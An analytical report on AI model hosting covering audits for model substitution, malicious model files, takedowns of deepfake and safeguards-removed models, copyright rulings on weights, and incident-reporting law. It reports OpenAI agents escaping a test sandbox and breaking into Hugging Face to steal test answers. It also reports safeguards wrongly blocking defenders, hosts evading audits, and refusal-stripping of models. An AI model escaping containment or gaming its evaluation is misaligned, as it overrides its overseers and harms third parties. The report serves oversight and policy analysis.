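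More sensitive tests find differences between nearly all hosts. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026) asked models for random numbers, which each model is bad at producing in its own way (*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*). They sent these requests through OpenRouter, a large router, to several hosts of one open-weight model, and could tell the two hosts apart in 14 of 15 pairs. They attribute this to real differences in numerical precision and low-level software.

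If nearly every host differs a little, an auditor needs a way to tell ordinary engineering from cheating. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) examined 37 OpenRouter endpoints for two open-weight models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B. Eight used 4-bit weights, two added their own system prompt, and six ignored the customer's setting for how random the answers should be (some did more than one). Even the official endpoint of Qwen's developer applied a penalty for reusing words. The paper's audit method wrongly flagged that endpoint in up to 27% of simulated audits until it was adjusted to allow for such penalties.

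Model substitution is hardest to detect when the host does it only some of the time. If it sends one request in ten to a cheaper model, an auditor who makes 200 requests gets about 180 answers from the genuine model and 20 from the substitute. Mei and colleagues score how surprising each answer would be if the genuine model had written it. They correct for shifts across the whole batch, which an honest change of settings would cause. If the host has used a substitute, a few answers still stand out after this correction.

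At this one-in-ten rate, the method detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 trials with different substitutes and settings. Each audit cost less than 16 cents in fees. In the main comparison, an adapted version of Gao and colleagues' test, calibrated to tolerate the same honest variation, never detected it. The new method was weakest when the substitute was the previous release of the same model. In one setting, it had at most a 7% chance of detecting the old release even when a quarter of the answers came from it. This is a serious safety gap because the old release may have a weakness that the new one fixed.

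A dishonest host can also try to recognise an audit. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes earlier work showing that hosts can escape detection by substituting another model at random or by treating benchmark questions differently. Auditors therefore do better with prompts that look like ordinary traffic.

The worst results come from intermediaries that resell closed models. Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, trained software to recognise 24 models from their answers to 55 questions, then tested ten commercial gateways. The software recognised 97% of the GPT-5 answers from the official service, and between 13% and 97% of those from the nine gateways that offered GPT-5, depending on the gateway. The researchers found nothing in the gateways' documents disclosing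 that they served anything other than the named model.

By the end of a 25-turn conversation, one gateway's version of GPT-4o also usually failed to recall facts that the official version recalled every time. The gateway may have switched models or cut the start of the conversation to save money. Cutting the start could also remove any safety instructions the customer had put there.

### Does harm vary by host?

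All these audits measure whether a model is the same, but hardly any measure whether it is as safe. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring safety. It studied "shadow APIs", unofficial resellers that offer models such as GPT-5 in countries where the developer doesn't sell them. It found 17 such services, which researchers had used in 187 academic papers, and tested three closely. Of 24 endpoints, 11 failed an identity check. The model that two resellers sold as GPT-5 resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model.

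The researchers sent harmful requests, disguised in several ways, to the resellers and the official services, and had another model score how harmful the answers were. The resellers' answers were scored as more harmful in some tests and less harmful in others. For GPT-5-mini, one reseller scored 0.04 on one attack, while the official service scored 0.02. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, all three resellers scored about 0.67 on an attack that writes the request backwards, while Google's service scored 0.90.

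The resellers' lower score may reflect a weaker model rather than a safer one. Their version of Gemini got about 37% of a set of medical exam questions right, compared with 84% for Google's. A weaker model may give fewer harmful answers because it can't read backwards text. Anyone who used these resellers to test Gemini's safety would have underestimated the risk from the real model.

No published study appears to have compared refusals or harmful answers across established hosts such as Bedrock, Foundry and Google's Agent Platform. This is surprising, since the test questions are public and identity audits cost very little. Abuse monitoring may be one obstacle, because a researcher who sends hundreds of jailbreaks to each host looks like an attacker and could lose the account.

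### Developers check their hosts

Some developers have started to check hosts themselves. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes complaints about poor benchmark scores for Moonshot's open-weight models. Many of the complaints came from wrong settings, but Moonshot then compared other companies' services with its own and found "widespread" differences. It has published a set of checks that takes about 15 hours to run on two large servers and covers settings, image input, long mathematical answers and tool use. Moonshot also gives hosts early access to new models so that they can find faults before customers do, and it plans a public leaderboard.

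None of Moonshot's checks covers refusals or harmful answers, so a host could get the top score for accuracy while serving a model that has lost some of its safety training. Moonshot also sells access to its own models, so it is grading competitors against its own service. It has a good reason to want them to run its models well, but an independent tester would be easier to trust.

### Files that attack the computer

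A simpler risk for people who download a model is that the file itself may be malicious. Many older models use pickle, a standard way of saving data in the Python programming language. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the saved data, and those instructions can run any command. Someone who loads a malicious file could lose passwords or control of the computer before the model answers any prompts. A host that runs models uploaded by strangers takes the same risk with its own servers.

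Hugging Face developed a safer format, safetensors, which contains only the numbers and a description of how to arrange them, so loading a file runs no code. Some models also need Python code from separate files, and safetensors doesn't protect against anything harmful in that code. Hugging Face scans uploads for malware and suspicious pickle instructions, and shows warnings beside the files. By April 2025 Protect AI, a security company that works with Hugging Face, had scanned about 1.4 million repositories on the site and reported 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models. The number of real attacks is presumably far smaller, because harmless files can contain suspicious instructions.

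Microsoft scans only part of its catalogue, so customers should check whether a community model has been scanned. Even a model that passes the scan may have been trained to give harmful answers.

### What faithful service would require

A duty to serve a model faithfully could not require every host to give identical answers. Pape and colleagues think removing all the variation is impractical, because some of it comes from the optimisations that let hosts serve many customers quickly. The duty also should not stop a host from adding a filter that makes a model safer. A more workable rule would let hosts change how they run a model if they disclose the changes.

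Hosts would have to publish their settings, including the precision, chat template, default system prompt, filters and length limits. Mei and colleagues found no stated precision for ten of the 37 endpoints they examined. Publishing the precision alone would not be enough because, as the programmer Simon Willison has pointed out, it doesn't reliably predict how well a hosted model will perform. Hosts may object that their settings are trade secrets. That is a fair argument for keeping software details private, but a much weaker one for hiding a system prompt that changes what customers' users are told.

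Hosts would also need to keep version records. For an open-weight model, a host can publish a hash, a short code computed from the weights that changes if anyone alters them. Hashes also help people who download models notice tampering, a greater worry since the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. Pape and colleagues recommend attaching an identifier for the whole system to every response, so that customers can see when the system has changed. After an incident, investigators could use it to identify the version that gave the harmful answer. But a dishonest host could publish the right hash and run a different model, so these records are useful only if somebody can check them.

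Outsiders would therefore need a right to test. Hosts would have to let approved researchers send harmful prompts from ordinary-looking accounts, without suspending those accounts, and publish results that name the hosts. Lin and colleagues disguised the names of the gateways they audited, so customers can't use the findings to avoid the bad ones. Hosts could also make the tests more exact by sharing the seed, the number that determines a model's random choices. *DiFR* (2025) proposes using the seed to repeat the same choices on a trusted copy of the model, so that auditors don't have to compare large numbers of answers.

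Identity tests work best for open-weight models. With a closed model, an outsider has no trusted copy and can only compare a host with the developer's own service, which may itself change without notice. The developer would have to do an exact check or give an independent tester the means to do it. An identity test also doesn't measure how much a difference matters for safety, so a host that changes its precision, template or filters should also rerun a short safety test on the service as customers receive it.

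## When do hosts take models down, and does removal work?

A host may not learn that a model is faulty or that people are misusing it until after listing it. A managed service can then end access for every customer at once, as AWS did with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. A repository can delete its copy or take one of several milder steps.

| Measure | What it prevents | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
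| Warning label | Use by people who did not know what the model does | Use by anyone who ignores the warning |
| Access request | Anonymous downloads, if somebody checks the details | Downloads by people who lie or whom the uploader is happy to supply |
| Disabled demo | Use in the browser by people without the skill or hardware to run the model | Downloads |
| Hiding from search | Discovery on the host's own site | Direct links from elsewhere |
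| Suspended account | Further uploads from that account | A new account under another name |
| Deletion | New downloads from that host | Existing copies, and uploads of them to any site |
| Ending a managed service | All use through that host | Use through other hosts that offer the model |

On Hugging Face, the uploader normally sets the conditions for requesting access to a model and decides whom to approve. This suits a university that wants to know who is using its research model, but it is a weak safeguard when the host is worried about the uploader.

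### GPT-4chan

Hugging Face had to improvise in 2022 when Kilcher uploaded GPT-4chan, which he had tuned on more than 130 million forum posts. One graduate student gave the browser demo four harmless tweets. It answered one with only a racial slur and another, about climate change, with an antisemitic conspiracy theory.

Three days after the upload, Delangue called Kilcher's experiment "pretty bad and inappropriate" on the model's discussion page. But Gorwa and Veale found that Hugging Face had no content policy for such a case and no moderation department like those of social platforms. The conditions Delangue first offered would have made the model harder for casual visitors to use but would not have stopped anyone from building a bot like Kilcher's, which needed only the weights.

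When Hugging Face blocked GPT-4chan completely, one anonymous user objected that "a model is a tool". Researchers could have used it to train software that detects hate speech, for example, but the block stopped them from downloading it too. Hugging Face could instead have approved researchers individually, but its staff would have had to check who they were.

### What the rules prohibit now

Hugging Face has since adopted a content policy that bans sexual content involving minors and sexual content "used for harassment, bullying, or created without explicit consent". It also bans models designed to disrupt computer systems, break into them or write malicious code. But the policy does not explicitly forbid models that imitate real people, as 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* pointed out in July 2025.

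Besides its rule on attack code, GitHub bans projects that are designed for making non-consensual intimate images, or that encourage people to make them.

Civitai has the simplest rule. Since May 2025 it has banned all models made to recreate a real person's likeness, whether or not the images are sexual. According to 404 Media, it did so under pressure from payment processors, which did not want to be associated with non-consensual pornography.

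Civitai's rule is easier to apply because moderators only have to recognise that a model imitates someone, not guess what people will do with it. The rule also removes harmless models, including two of Vladimir Putin that people might have wanted for satire. Hugging Face's rules protect satire better, but they depend on a model's purpose, which uploaders can disguise.

### Tools that undress people

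In July 2026 the European non-profit AI Forensics published *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026), an audit of Hugging Face's Spaces. Spaces are small web applications that let people use a model in the browser. Hugging Face hosts them and usually supplies the computers, so here it acts more like a managed service than a repository. The audit had three parts, each with its own sample.

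The researchers collected up to 100 of the most-liked Spaces for each of 14 kinds of generative task. They then used a language model to look for moderation in the source code of the nearly 500 that produced images or video. Only 3% checked the output, and none checked the prompts or pictures that users sent in. This method could miss safeguards outside the application's own code, such as a model trained to refuse.

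They therefore also tested nine of the models behind the leading image-editing Spaces. They gave each model an AI-generated picture of a clothed woman and a six-word request to make her topless, and did not try to get around any safeguards. Seven produced the requested image. Nine is a small sample, but Hugging Face's own ranking put these tools first.

To find out what people wanted from such tools, the researchers set up image-editing Spaces that recorded requests and returned an error message instead of a picture. In a week, the Spaces received 1,081 different requests in 33 languages. About 790 of them (73%) were sexual. Of the sexual requests, about 655 (83%) were to undress or otherwise sexualise the person in the picture, who was nearly always a woman, and about 53 targeted a minor. Only 3.6% of all requests involved a recognisable public figure.

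It is doubtful that the 73% is a lower bound, though Bouchaud and Semenzin call it one because they hadn't advertised the Spaces as sexual. They recorded no account details, for good privacy reasons, so one person who kept rewording a request after each error could have counted many times. People with innocent pictures to edit can also use many well-known apps that refuse sexual requests. The experiment still shows that some people come to ordinary-looking Spaces to undress women and children, and the other tests suggest that most of the popular tools would let them.

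The audit also found pages that compared undressing services by price and by how well they preserved the victim's face. WIRED reported that some pages promoting such services disappeared after it contacted Hugging Face, though the company did not answer WIRED's questions before publication. Hugging Face later acknowledged a "gap" in the safeguards that some developers used, and said it could not technically filter prompts or scan outputs across the whole platform. Both statements are quoted or described secondhand in a letter from US Senator Maggie Hassan, published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026). Hassan asked the company to explain what it had tried and why those efforts had not worked.

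Paul Bouchaud told WIRED that Hugging Face could "easily filter" what goes into and comes out of a Space. Hugging Face's answer is more plausible than it sounds, because each Space runs its own code and may handle pictures differently, so one filter might not fit them all. But a host can test an application without reading anyone's prompts. On 5 August, AI Forensics' project page, *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), announced a prototype that automatically finds Spaces able to make these images. A developer could change a Space after it passed, so Hugging Face would have to repeat the test. It could start with the most popular image tools, which would cover a large share of the use with little effort.

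France's High Commissioner for Children, Sarah El Haïry, referred the findings to the European Commission, the French media regulator and the police service that handles reports of illegal online content, according to *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA capables de créer* (Loupia, 2026).

### Where Civitai's models went

Models that imitate a particular person are usually small add-on files, called LoRAs, that adjust a general image model. In *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute counted almost 35,000 such deepfake models that anyone could download, most of them on Civitai. They identified the models by their names, descriptions and tags. People had downloaded the models almost 15 million times. According to a summary of the paper, 96% of the models targeted women, and many were evidently meant for making intimate images,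 against the hosts' terms.

Civitai's ban came in the same month as the study. The company gave uploaders a short time before it removed their models, and some users spent that time organising to save them. They downloaded the models, wrote software to transfer them in batches and uploaded them to Hugging Face. By July 2025, 404 Media had found more than 5,000 of the models there, compared with at least 50,000 that Civitai had deleted.

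The copies had names like "Test model", so a moderator reading the page would have seen nothing wrong. Searching Hugging Face for a celebrity's name would not have found them, and neither would the researchers' method of reading names and tags. People found them through a separate website that linked each model's old name to its new address, so hiding the copies from Hugging Face's search would have made no difference.

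The archive listed each model's hash, which made its contents traceable. Two researchers at the University of Zurich, Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic, had recorded the hashes of the models that Civitai deleted, and 404 Media used their list to find the copies. Hugging Face could have compared the same list with its own files and blocked exact matches, even if the files had been renamed. An uploader can defeat this check by changing a file slightly, but the check would have caught a batch transfer of unaltered files.

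Hugging Face appears to have relied on other people to find the models. More than a week after 404 Media's article, *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, in the AI publication Transformer, reported that the copies were still up. One had been on the site for almost five months and was for making sexual images of an actress who looked like a teenager in its previews. After Transformer sent a list of addresses, Hugging Face removed some of the models but left the most prolific uploaders' accounts open. Its head of communications encouraged people to report anything that broke the rules.

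Most of those accounts still seemed to exist a year later, although Hugging Face had removed some or all of their files and the model of the actress was gone. Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official*, from June 2026, found another user with more than a dozen tools for making fake nude images of political figures, including sitting members of Congress. The following month Benjamin Shultz, a researcher at the American Sunlight Project, told WIRED that dozens of models on the site still named real people. Their sample pictures now showed bare shoulders instead of nudity, which Shultz took as an attempt to avoid moderators.

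Hugging Face acts much faster against malware. On 24 November 2026 an AI agent uploaded models containing password-stealing software, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026). Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories involved the same day, though its scanner had not flagged at least one of them. Two days later an outside researcher scanned all 3.27 million public models on the site and found five that hid a Windows trojan, a program that gives an attacker control of the computer. Faisal's *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (2026) reports that people had downloaded the five models 2,428 times before Hugging Face disabled them, and that a copy of one was still available on another site.

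Some of this difference is reasonable. Hardly anyone defends password-stealing software, and a scanner can look for it in the file, whereas identifying a deepfake model requires running or tracing it. Malware also harms Hugging Face's own users, who will leave if the site isn't safe, while most of the women in deepfake images don't use the site. The company therefore has less commercial reason to look for deepfake models, but that doesn't explain why it kept the accounts of people who had uploaded them in bulk.

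### The dispute over safeguards-removed models

A safeguards-removed model is an open-weight model that someone has altered so that it no longer refuses harmful requests. In July 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with tags such as "abliterated" or "uncensored", according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), an investigation for Transformer. That was about one in 450 of the models on the site. They range from small models that people use to write explicit fiction to some of the most capable open-weight models. The count excludes altered models without such tags.

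In early October, Hugging Face took down one of these, a version of GLM-5.3, a model by the Chinese developer Z.ai. The uploader had labelled it "abliterated for offensive cyber". Another altered GLM-5.3 from the same uploader, without "for offensive cyber" in its name, stayed on the site. Users had to accept conditions to download it, and the uploader claimed that it refused only 7.5% of harmful requests. Hugging Face did not say why it had removed one and kept the other.

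A possible explanation is that the policy bans models "designed" for attacks, and removing a model's refusals does not prove that purpose. If so, the outcome depended on how the uploader described the model, although the two files could be equally useful to a criminal. But the host did not apply even this rule consistently. Stokel-Walker found another altered GLM-5.3 advertised as "built for offensive cybersecurity". Its makers said they had tested it by generating working ransomware.

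The models can do real damage. In September, Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 wrote working attacks on known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. In separate tests, a version of the model without its safeguards complied with every harmful request. Browser makers usually fix known flaws quickly, so these attacks mainly threaten the many people who have not installed the updates.

Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops software for removing refusals, describes the result as an "answering machine" and calls the original safety training "censorship". *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026) reports his claim that most of the demand comes from legitimate research. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, agrees that unrestricted models help security professionals investigate weaknesses. A defender may need to write an attack to test whether it works, and an ordinary model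 may refuse to help.

Hugging Face had this problem itself when attackers broke into its systems in July. According to *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026), the company found that the safeguards on American models obstructed its defence and used a Chinese model instead. This is good evidence that refusals can hinder defenders, but weaker evidence that defenders need models that refuse nothing or that strangers should be able to download such models.

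Woodward also calls the altered models "a natural magnet for the bad guys". Determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but Woodward sees a difference between that and offering the finished model to everyone. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks the benefits do not outweigh the risks. Andrew Arditi, whose research helped explain how models refuse requests, feels "a bit torn" and would like people to study ways to customise models while keeping some of the safeguards.

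Deleting these models would mostly affect people who lack the skill to alter one themselves. That group includes many would-be attackers, so deletion would have some benefit, but it also includes students and small security teams. The case for restriction is much stronger for a model that can write working attacks than for a small one that tells rude jokes. A host could leave the weaker models alone and require verified identity and a stated purpose for access to the most capable ones. Hugging Face would have to approve access requests itself, because an uploader who advertises a model for attacks is unlikely to turn attackers away.

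### How much a deletion achieves

Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator, is probably the best-known model to be removed from a repository. The company Runway published it on Hugging Face in 2022. In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that the dataset used to train it included links to images of child sexual abuse. The observatory recommended that sites stop distributing versions of the model that lacked safeguards, where feasible. Runway removed the model in August 2024 without giving a public reason.

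If the removal was meant to take the model out of circulation, it failed. By then people had been downloading the model for almost two years and had built thousands of others from it. Some of them put copies of the original back on Hugging Face under almost the same name, where anyone could find them. The removal mainly broke programs that automatically fetched the model from Runway's address, and these didn't work again until somebody changed the address.

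Civitai's ban worked better. The 5,000 copies on Hugging Face were about a tenth of the models Civitai had deleted, although uploaders were still adding more. They were also harder to find, since people had to know the archive existed. These figures don't show how much abuse the ban prevented, because nobody reported how often people used the copies, and the archivists may have saved the most popular models first.

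A deleted deepfake model is also easy to replace. According to the Oxford study, making a deepfake LoRA takes very little time and computing power, so someone who cannot find a deleted one may just make another. A large general-purpose model costs far more to build, so deleting one before it spreads could be more effective. The host would have to act quickly, since a popular model can gain thousands of downloads in a day.

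*Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) found that a disproportionate share of sexual AI video online came from a small number of models, and that altered versions of those models spread largely through a few sites, including Civitai. This gives some reason to think that a few companies could limit their spread. If those sites all refused the same files, uploaders would have to use less familiar sites with fewer visitors. But when only one site acts, as Civitai did, uploaders can move to another.

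Managed services don't have this problem with copies. Their customers can switch to another host in minutes if the developer has released the weights, but may have no other host if it hasn't.

### Do the weights contain a copy?

Hosts also remove material because the law requires it. In two rulings in November 2025, courts disagreed about whether a model's weights contain copies of the works it was trained on.

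The first was *Getty Images v Stability AI*, which the High Court in London decided on 4 November. Getty, a photograph agency, accused the developer of Stable Diffusion of using its pictures without permission. It dropped its claim about the training because it could not show that any had happened in Britain. The rest of its main copyright claim concerned the finished model. British law forbids people to import or distribute an "infringing copy" of a work if they know, or have reason to believe, that it is one. Getty argued that the model was such a copy because making it in Britain would have involved copying the photographs.

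The judge, Joanna Smith, accepted that an infringing copy could be intangible, like a file in the cloud. But she ruled that the weights of Stable Diffusion were not an infringing copy, because they did not store the photographs and never had. Getty won only a limited part of its trademark claim, over images in which the model reproduced Getty's watermark. In December the judge gave Getty permission to appeal on the copyright question.

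A week after the London ruling, a regional court in Munich decided *GEMA v OpenAI*. GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, had sued over the lyrics of nine well-known songs. OpenAI's models reproduced much of the lyrics in response to simple prompts. OpenAI said its models did not store particular texts and that users were responsible for what they got the models to write. The court disagreed on both points. It held that the lyrics were fixed in the weights, and that this counted as copying even though the text existed only as numbers spread across the model. The ruling was open to appeal.

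The two cases had different facts. The London court accepted that the model did not store the pictures, while the Munich judges could see the lyrics in the output almost word for word. A court could agree with both rulings if it asked how easily someone can extract a particular work. The rulings still differ in emphasis, with the Munich court concerned mainly with whether a work could be recovered and the London court with whether the model stored it.

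Neither case was against a host, but both could affect hosts. The Munich ruling supports Gorwa and Veale's argument that storing a model can amount to storing a passage it has memorised. That argument would apply to both repositories and cloud companies. The London ruling would not necessarily protect them, because the judge accepted that a file could be an infringing copy. A host that knowingly distributed weights containing such a copy might therefore be liable.

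A host also can't remove one song from a model the way a website can delete one file. A managed service can block the lyrics in its answers, but under the Munich court's reasoning the weights would still contain the copy. A repository can't block answers, so it would have to delete the whole model, including for lawful uses, or wait for the developer to release a corrected version. A host that receives a complaint about a few lines of text therefore has a much larger decision to make than a website would, usually without a way to check what else the weights contain.

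### What fair removal needs

Fair removal requires a consistent reason, which Hugging Face lacked in its handling of political voice models. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* found that the site removed singing models of Xi but still hosted models that did essentially the same thing with Joe Biden's voice. One of Hugging Face's co-founders had justified a removal partly by saying that impersonation without consent broke the site's terms. By that reasoning, Hugging Face should also have removed the Biden models and the thousands of celebrity models that arrived from Civitai in 2025.

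A useful explanation would include the rule and the feature of the model that broke it. If Hugging Face had given one for GLM-5.3 in October, other uploaders would know whether the problem was the missing safeguards or the advertised purpose. Some would use the explanation to disguise their models better. That is a real drawback, but they already disguise them, and honest uploaders currently have to guess what is allowed.

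A host should be careful about publishing the hashes of models it removes. The Civitai archive used hashes to help people find deleted models, and a public list could be used the same way. Sharing the list privately would let other hosts block the same files without publicizing them.

People who depend on a model also need to know that it will be removed. A managed service has its customers' email addresses, so it can tell them when access will end and suggest a replacement. A repository often doesn't know who uses a model, but it can leave a notice at the model's old web address with the date and reason for removal. Such a notice would have spared users of Stable Diffusion 1.5 some confusion. Advance notice makes sense for a model with an ordinary fault or a licensing problem, but not for malware or a tool for making child abuse images. With deepfake models, it gives people time to make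 copies, as Civitai found.

Uploaders need a way to appeal, preferably to someone who did not make the original decision. A host should block access to a disputed model before deleting it, so that it can restore the model if the decision was wrong. Otherwise, a researcher who uploaded a hateful model to train a filter might lose the only public copy. Judging 50,000 celebrity models one at a time would be slow, but a host could decide once whether to allow such models and then hear appeals from uploaders who say theirs was misclassified.

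The person a model depicts needs a right of appeal too. Someone who finds a model of their own face may have no account on the site and no idea which rule the model breaks. Hassan's letter asked Hugging Face to describe how such a person could notify the company. A fair procedure would also tell them what the host decided and let them challenge a refusal. The copies from Civitai had meaningless names, so few victims could find them unaided. The host would therefore also have to search for other copies of any file it removed.

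## Who must be told when something goes wrong?

When a host removes a model or closes an account, it deals with the problem only on its own service. The developer, other hosts of the same model and the people who could be harmed may still not know about it. Whether the host must tell any of them depends on what happened, and people use "incident" for at least four different kinds of event.

### Four kinds of incident

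When someone breaks into the host's own systems, the host is usually the first to notice, and its main duties come from data protection law. In the EU, a company responsible for personal data normally has 72 hours to tell the regulator about a breach, and a company that handles the data on its behalf must tell the responsible company without undue delay. If thieves took the insurer's prompts from Microsoft's machines, Microsoft would have to tell the insurer, and the insurer would have to tell the regulator. After an earlier break-in, Hugging Face informed affected users, law enforcement and data protection authorities, according to TechRadar's *Hugging Face reveals "unauthorized access" to AI model hosting platform*.

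A managed service that monitors traffic may notice when a customer misuses a model. A repository will probably hear about misuse from a victim, a researcher or a journalist. Neither the EU's AI Act nor the new American state laws on advanced AI appear to require a host to report a customer for misusing another company's model.

Sometimes the model itself behaves harmfully, for example by deceiving its developer or attacking a system nobody told it to attack. The developer will see this if it happens in a test, and the customer may see it if it happens in a product. The new reporting laws mostly cover this kind of event, and they bind the developer.

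Finally, a host may discover illegal material. US federal law requires online service providers to report any images of child sexual abuse they know about to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), though it doesn't require them to search for such images. AWS says it may report images it finds on Bedrock to NCMEC. This is the only case in which the duty to report clearly falls on the company that finds the problem, regardless of who built the model.

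### Who has to report, and how fast

| Rule | Who must report | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI (voluntary) | Developers of the most capable models | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
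| California's SB 53 (in force) | Frontier developers | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours to a suitable authority if lives are in imminent danger |
| New York's RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Frontier developers | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours, or 24 hours to a suitable authority if lives are in imminent danger |
| US federal law on child sexual abuse material (in force) | Online service providers | NCMEC | As soon as reasonably possible |

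The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay, and the code sets deadlines in days. Those duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Under Article 73 of the Act, companies that provide high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, normally have 15 days to report a serious incident. A host that only serves someone else's general-purpose model falls into neither group.

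California's law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 calculations. Amazon would therefore have to report on a model of that size if it trained the model itself, but not on Claude, which Anthropic trained.

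A "critical safety incident" under SB 53 can be any of four things:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law sets at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour

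New York uses the same definition. The governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that developers can already register. A similar law in Illinois starts in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

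California's 15-day reporting period starts when the developer discovers the incident. New York's 72-hour period can start slightly earlier, when the developer learns enough for a "reasonable belief" that one has occurred, according to New York State Senate's *S. 8828*. The host's knowledge doesn't start either period, and neither law requires a host that sees an incident to tell the developer. If the host doesn't, the developer's reporting period may never start.

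Hosts don't reliably receive warnings either. California may forward a developer's report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or state agencies, but the law does not mention companies that host the model. The reports are exempt from public records requests. From 2027 the state will publish an annual summary with the names removed, but it would be too late and too vague to help a host decide whether to keep selling a model.

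### The break-in at Hugging Face

The best-documented incident involving a host was both a break-in at Hugging Face and a case of harmful behaviour by OpenAI's models. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. It had made them less likely to refuse and had left off the classifiers that block high-risk cyber activity in its public products. According to OpenAI (2026), the models escaped the test environment through an unknown flaw in another company's software, worked out that Hugging Face might be storing the test answers, and broke in to get them. One model was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells. The other, which did most of the damage, was a research model that OpenAI never planned to release.

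The agents entered Hugging Face's live systems on Saturday 11 July, and the company cut off their access on the Monday, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. Hugging Face detected them with software that uses language models to sort security alerts. It closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and began replacing passwords and keys. It also changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches someone within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests the weekend had slowed its response.

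Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) told the public on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had reached some internal datasets and several credentials. The company had found no sign of tampering with public models, which mattered most to people who download them. It had also reported the incident to law enforcement and hired outside investigators, but did not yet know whose agent was involved. It promised to contact anyone affected and advised all users to replace their access tokens.

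OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a worried customer asking whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. According to OpenAI's technical report, a monitoring tool flagged odd account activity inside its research systems on 19 July, but nobody connected it with Hugging Face at first. A day later, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account on another service. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials during its own response. Hugging Face had also found the same account and the name of an OpenAI server. On 21 July, OpenAI announced that its models were responsible.

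James (2026), in *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind*, counts the ten days from the weekend of the attack. OpenAI says that for nearly all of that time it did not know its models were responsible, and that it told Hugging Face within about a day of finding out. But it had earlier chances to find out. Its staff opened a security incident on 5 July, after the agents' activity knocked out an internal service, and the agents were using Hugging Face accounts to relay internet traffic as early as 26 May. OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

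The Record, a cybersecurity news site, pointed out that the companies' first accounts did not quite match. OpenAI described stolen credentials and an unknown flaw, while Hugging Face described a malicious dataset. The difference would have mattered to other repositories that wanted to know what to check for. OpenAI's technical report later described all three.

The companies also differed in how much they disclosed. In late July Hugging Face published a 23-page report, while OpenAI added seven bullet points to its statement, a contrast Forlini (2026) complained about in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. OpenAI published its full report in August, saying that its agents had run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers. It also let the research organisations METR and Redwood Research investigate. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports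 that they could examine only 18 days of activity and agreed not to assess how well OpenAI had investigated or fixed the problem. Outsiders therefore know a lot about what the models did, but have to rely mostly on OpenAI for what its staff knew and when.

### Safeguards that blocked the defenders

To find out what the agents had touched, Hugging Face had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions. It first gave the logs to advanced models that other companies host. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. Hugging Face did not name the models, but James identifies them as Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, and finished in hours what it says would usually take days. Because it ran the model on its own machines, no stolen credentials left the company.

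The complaint is fair, although Hugging Face said it was not arguing against safeguards on hosted models. A filter that checks only the text can't easily distinguish a defender's log from an attacker's plan. It also needs information about who is asking, and a company in the middle of a break-in has little time to prove it is a legitimate defender. OpenAI has a programme that gives vetted security teams fuller access to its models, but it admitted Hugging Face only after the incident. Hosts could do this vetting in advance, at least for companies that store other people's models or data. Hugging Face advises defenders to keep a capable model ready on their own hardware, which is good advice for companies that can afford the hardware.

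### Why California's law did not apply

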